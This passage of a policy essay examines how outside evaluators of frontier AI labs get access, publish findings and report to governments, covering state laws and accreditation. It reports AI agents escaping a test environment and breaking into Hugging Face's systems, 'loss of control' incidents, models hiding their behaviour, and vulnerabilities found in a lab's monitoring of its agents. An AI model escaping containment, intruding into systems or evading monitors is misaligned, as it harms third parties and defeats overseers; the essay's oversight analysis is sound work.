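Employees can tell an evaluator about doubts they never wrote down. Apollo can suggest staff to talk to, but it may speak freely only with those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages.

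OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Treating a first attempt as a pilot is fair. But a company that chooses whom evaluators interview can leave out the person with the most awkward information, even if it chooses people only for their seniority.

Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer says that her team ignored a warning for two weeks. Apollo can publish the delay if the logs show it. But if her memory is the only evidence and OpenAI won't confirm it, the public may learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, but not what she said.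 This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and an official with legal powers can still use the reported refusal to work out roughly where to start asking.

### What an evaluator may tell an official

The protocols in OpenAI's announcement have headings on scope, security, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, but none on contact with governments. The contracts themselves may cover it. Reports of Anthropic's terms concentrate on publication. None of this establishes whether METR may answer a regulator's private question.

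The publication terms give some indication of what an evaluator may tell a government. An evaluator can presumably tell an official anything it is free to publish, so METR could send the Commerce Department its findings about Anthropic, apart from any redacted text, on the day it publishes them. Where Anthropic has required a redaction, METR could say that it disagreed with the redaction but could not reveal the missing text. SecureBio needs permission to publish, so it probably also needs permission to brief a minister.

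Evaluators already volunteer some concerns. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Updates*, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident and similar risks across the industry. Testifying lets an evaluator reach legislators without going through the developer, but the evaluator is still bound by any duty of confidentiality.

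The investigation also shows that an evaluator may have little information to pass on. The team had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, describes those agents' outputs as often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. So even a senator who could demand every file would have received an incomplete account.

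A government can also legally compel disclosure. A private confidentiality agreement doesn't normally defeat a valid subpoena, although it may require the evaluator to warn the developer so that the developer can object. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing in advance on how to handle compelled disclosure, because developers may fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties. That fear is reasonable. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, which could include an evaluator's report in OpenAI's files.

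Another pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, shows how much a government misses without such powers. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

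Publishing all 61 pages might have helped someone evade the monitoring. That was a good reason not to publish them all, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them from a government office with secure facilities. An agreement could name one such office and let the evaluator answer its lawful questions in confidence. The developer would normally receive a copy of each question and answer, so it could correct errors and see whether the office was pressing for a particular conclusion.

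### Who edits, and who pays

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms: private staff interviews, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

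The disagreement is hard to resolve because the same fact can be commercially valuable and essential to judging a risk. For example, a training technique might explain why a model hides its mistakes and also be something a competitor would like to copy. The evaluator could publish the conclusion and say that it rests on a confidential technique, while a second evaluator checks the reasoning in private. The public would then have to trust two evaluators instead of one, but the developer would no longer decide alone whether the redaction mattered.

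OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, according to the principles it announced in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes more sense for a weakness an attacker could use than for a finding that the company ignored its own safety policy, since publishing the latter would mainly harm the company's reputation. A single waiting period for every kind of finding would therefore delay some findings unnecessarily.

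Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what evaluators examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine is not a neutral critic, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But its point about different terms is a good one, because a government that compares Apollo's report with Transluce's cannot easily tell whether a difference reflects the models or the access each evaluator had.

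Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this gave it "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Some redactions removed supporting detail without an explicit note in the report. A government therefore cannot treat the absence of a public dispute as proof that METR agreed with every redaction.

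Money creates a similar dependence. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its work with developers, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. By August METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help it survive the loss of free tokens but cannot buy access to an unreleased model. In assessing who controls an evaluator's resources, Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the period the grants cover, but credits from a provider as only partly so.

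Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. Its other partnerships look less independent. One planned evaluator, Faculty, is part of the consulting company Accenture, and Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic worked with Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. Faculty might still do excellent tests, but an evaluator whose parent company is building a business with the developer has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than one funded by grants.

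Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is doubtful for a different reason. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. According to the blog, Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. Goodfire's specialists will help debug training runs, and their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though some will be published. This is probably valuable safety work, but a government shouldn't count it as an outside check.

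### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Before announcing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* attributes the dismissals to the transfer of confidential information to METR. thezvi describes the ostensible reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether it justified the dismissals.

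All three researchers have criticised the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argue that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed the company publicly, and that nobody had a good answer.

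These accounts mostly concern different questions, so the researchers could be right that OpenAI's programme is too restrictive even if one of them broke a confidentiality rule and the company had a valid reason for the dismissals. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who gives away trade secrets. But the remaining staff may not know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious choice is to say less.

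A written rule would help more than a general assurance. OpenAI could state that any employee may tell an embedded evaluator anything relevant to the agreed assessment, and that the evaluator must keep it confidential until both sides agree on what the report may include. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR like alignment colleagues comes close to such a rule. Without one, officials will receive reports based on what employees thought they could safely say.

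### The White House Accord

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September. Under the accord, the outside auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, with no specified route from there to the government.

If officials neither choose the auditor nor see a draft, this design gives them little opportunity to change the auditor's conclusions. A board can also order a repair quickly. But directors have duties to the company, and a committee that reads "the monitoring misses a third of serious incidents" may tell the White House only that the company is improving its monitoring.

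The White House could still call the company and ask for more. The accord provides no formal procedure, so such a call might leave no record, and a company hoping for a government contract would find it hard to refuse. A better rule would require the committee to send a designated authority the auditor's own summary and the company's response. The authority could ask written questions but not request changes.

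The first four assessments at OpenAI may also leave out the information a board most needs. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo can examine whether a model would hide its behaviour, but a board or government also needs to know whether anyone stopped the model when a monitor raised an alarm.

### What five state laws provide

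State laws impose firmer duties, but they mostly collect information from developers instead of evaluators.

| Law | What the state or public receives | From whom | Who controls the choice of evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk assessments, sent to a state office | Large developers | The law does not require an outside audit |
| California SB 813 | Evidence of expertise, independence and methods | Evaluators that want official status | The state grants the status; developers need not hire anyone |
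| California AB 1405 | Registrations, by 2029 | AI auditors | The state keeps the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published safety framework, with yearly compliance audits from 2028 | Large developers | The developer hires the auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Reports of serious safety incidents | Large developers | The law relies on developers' own reports |

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services normally receives a summary every three months of a developer's assessment of risks from models it uses internally. The public would otherwise rarely hear about these risks. But the office depends on the developer for both the assessment and the summary, and the state has no auditor to choose, dismiss or instruct. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but an embedded evaluator on METR's payroll would probably not count as the developer's employee.

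New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident report is harder to soften than a general judgement of risk, because other people may have seen the event. But it arrives only after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer recognises the event as an incident. Officials could compare the reports with an embedded evaluator's findings if they had a right to see those findings.

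California's other two laws deal with evaluators instead. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency decides which evaluators get official status, and AB 1405 adds a register of AI auditors. The register is useful for seeing who works in the field, but registration alone doesn't give anyone access to an auditor's findings.

Illinois comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. But the developer hires the auditor, so it can presumably replace one it finds too strict. The state decides what the audit must cover, and the auditor still has to judge whether the developer complied.

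An annual audit also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in under five months. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined, and that evaluators should reassess a model after an update. An audit of a company's procedures can stay valid longer than a score for one model, but the state should still require the auditor to name the models whose records it checked.

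Connecticut has given the state a larger role through a pilot programme that lets it select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own standards. This stops developers from picking a lenient evaluator but gives officials a similar power. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER AI Act, would instead require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. Given what happened to the department's own testing centre in 2026, Congress would need to protect those licences from political use.

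### Going to the government as a last resort

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a series of steps for escalating evaluators' concerns, in which only some would reach a government. An evaluator would first take a concern to a senior employee responsible for safety. A serious or unresolved concern would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if the other steps had failed. Evaluators would also publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and developers would explain which recommendations they intended to adopt.

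Keeping the government at the top of the ladder should encourage employees to speak. An engineer may be willing to admit a mistake to someone who will help to fix it, but not to someone who will report it to a regulator the same afternoon. An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose employees know of 100 serious problems:

| Rule | Problems the evaluator hears of | Problems the government hears of | Problems fixed or known to the government |
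|---|---|---|---|
| Never tell the government | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Tell it only about problems the company doesn't fix | 55 | 10 | 55 |
| Tell it about every problem | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Here the company fixes 45 problems under each of the first two rules. Reporting only what remains unfixed slightly reduces candour but deals with the most problems. Reporting everything gives officials more information for policy, and it would also deal with the most problems if more than 55 of them still reached the evaluator.

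That may be possible in some fields. Inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, where the law gives them access whether or not the staff like it. An embedded evaluator with good access can also read logs and code, and so relies less than an outsider on what staff say in confidence. The example probably exaggerates the loss for problems that leave a clear trace, but it is more realistic for near misses and private doubts.

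A voluntary programme is also weak because the developer can end it. If METR reported every concern to a regulator, Anthropic might let the agreement lapse, and neither METR nor the regulator would learn anything more. A law requiring access would remove that threat. Until such a law exists, reporting only unresolved concerns seems the better compromise, with an exception for imminent danger.

The ladder needs a rule on who decides that the earlier steps have failed. If the developer decides, it can delay escalation by repeatedly promising a fix. The evaluator should therefore be able to go to the government after a fixed period, perhaps ten business days for an ordinary serious concern. It should include the developer's reply, since the developer may have fixed the problem in a way the evaluator hasn't understood. Where possible, the evaluator should take the concern to an authority that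 doesn't buy the developer's models or decide on its export licences.

### Accreditation and a shared fund

Accreditation lets a government rely on private evaluators without commissioning them. An official body checks their competence and conflicts of interest, then leaves the evaluation to them. Kalkar and colleagues allow this body to be part of a regulator or separate from one. Either way, the body has considerable power over evaluators, who could lose much of their work if they lost accreditation.

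Suppose an evaluator's accreditation expires in March and it plans to publish an unwelcome report in February. An official may be able to delay publication just by asking whether the renewal application is "complete", without mentioning the report. To reduce this risk, the accreditor could renew accreditation for several years at a time, refuse it only on published criteria, and give reasons for any refusal, which the evaluator could appeal. The rule for credit ratings, which lets regulators inspect an agency's process but not interfere with its conclusions, would also suit an accreditor.

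Checking evaluators' methods is more delicate. Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies may be premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether advanced systems might try to undermine human control, and a good benchmark score may mean only that a model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. If an accreditor approved one method now, evaluators would have a reason to keep using it after its faults became known. The accreditor could instead require evaluators to document their methods, disclose their access and publish as much evidence as they safely can.

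Accreditation doesn't settle who hires the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates. A clearinghouse could do this by collecting fees from developers, selecting a qualified evaluator and paying it. The developer still bears the cost but cannot reward a lenient evaluator with the next contract.

Suppose five evaluators would catch 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of dangerous models, all with the same rate of false alarms. A developer that wants an easy result will choose the one that catches 50%, which would miss five out of ten dangerous models on average. If the clearinghouse picks the evaluator at random, the average falls to three. Random selection also prevents officials from picking the strictest evaluator for a company they dislike and the most lenient for one they favour.

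The clearinghouse would need to choose at random from evaluators qualified for the particular question, because a purely random choice could assign biologists to test a hacking tool. In a small field, only two evaluators might qualify. The clearinghouse would also have to exclude any with a recent commercial tie to the developer. The developer would still control access unless a law required it to cooperate, as the EU's rules do in some circumstances.

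The clearinghouse could give a ministry another way to influence findings if the ministry appointed its managers or could cut its budget. Publishing the selection rules and the result of each draw would make favouritism easier to detect. The clearinghouse should also set the evaluator's fee before testing starts and pay it whatever the evaluator concludes.
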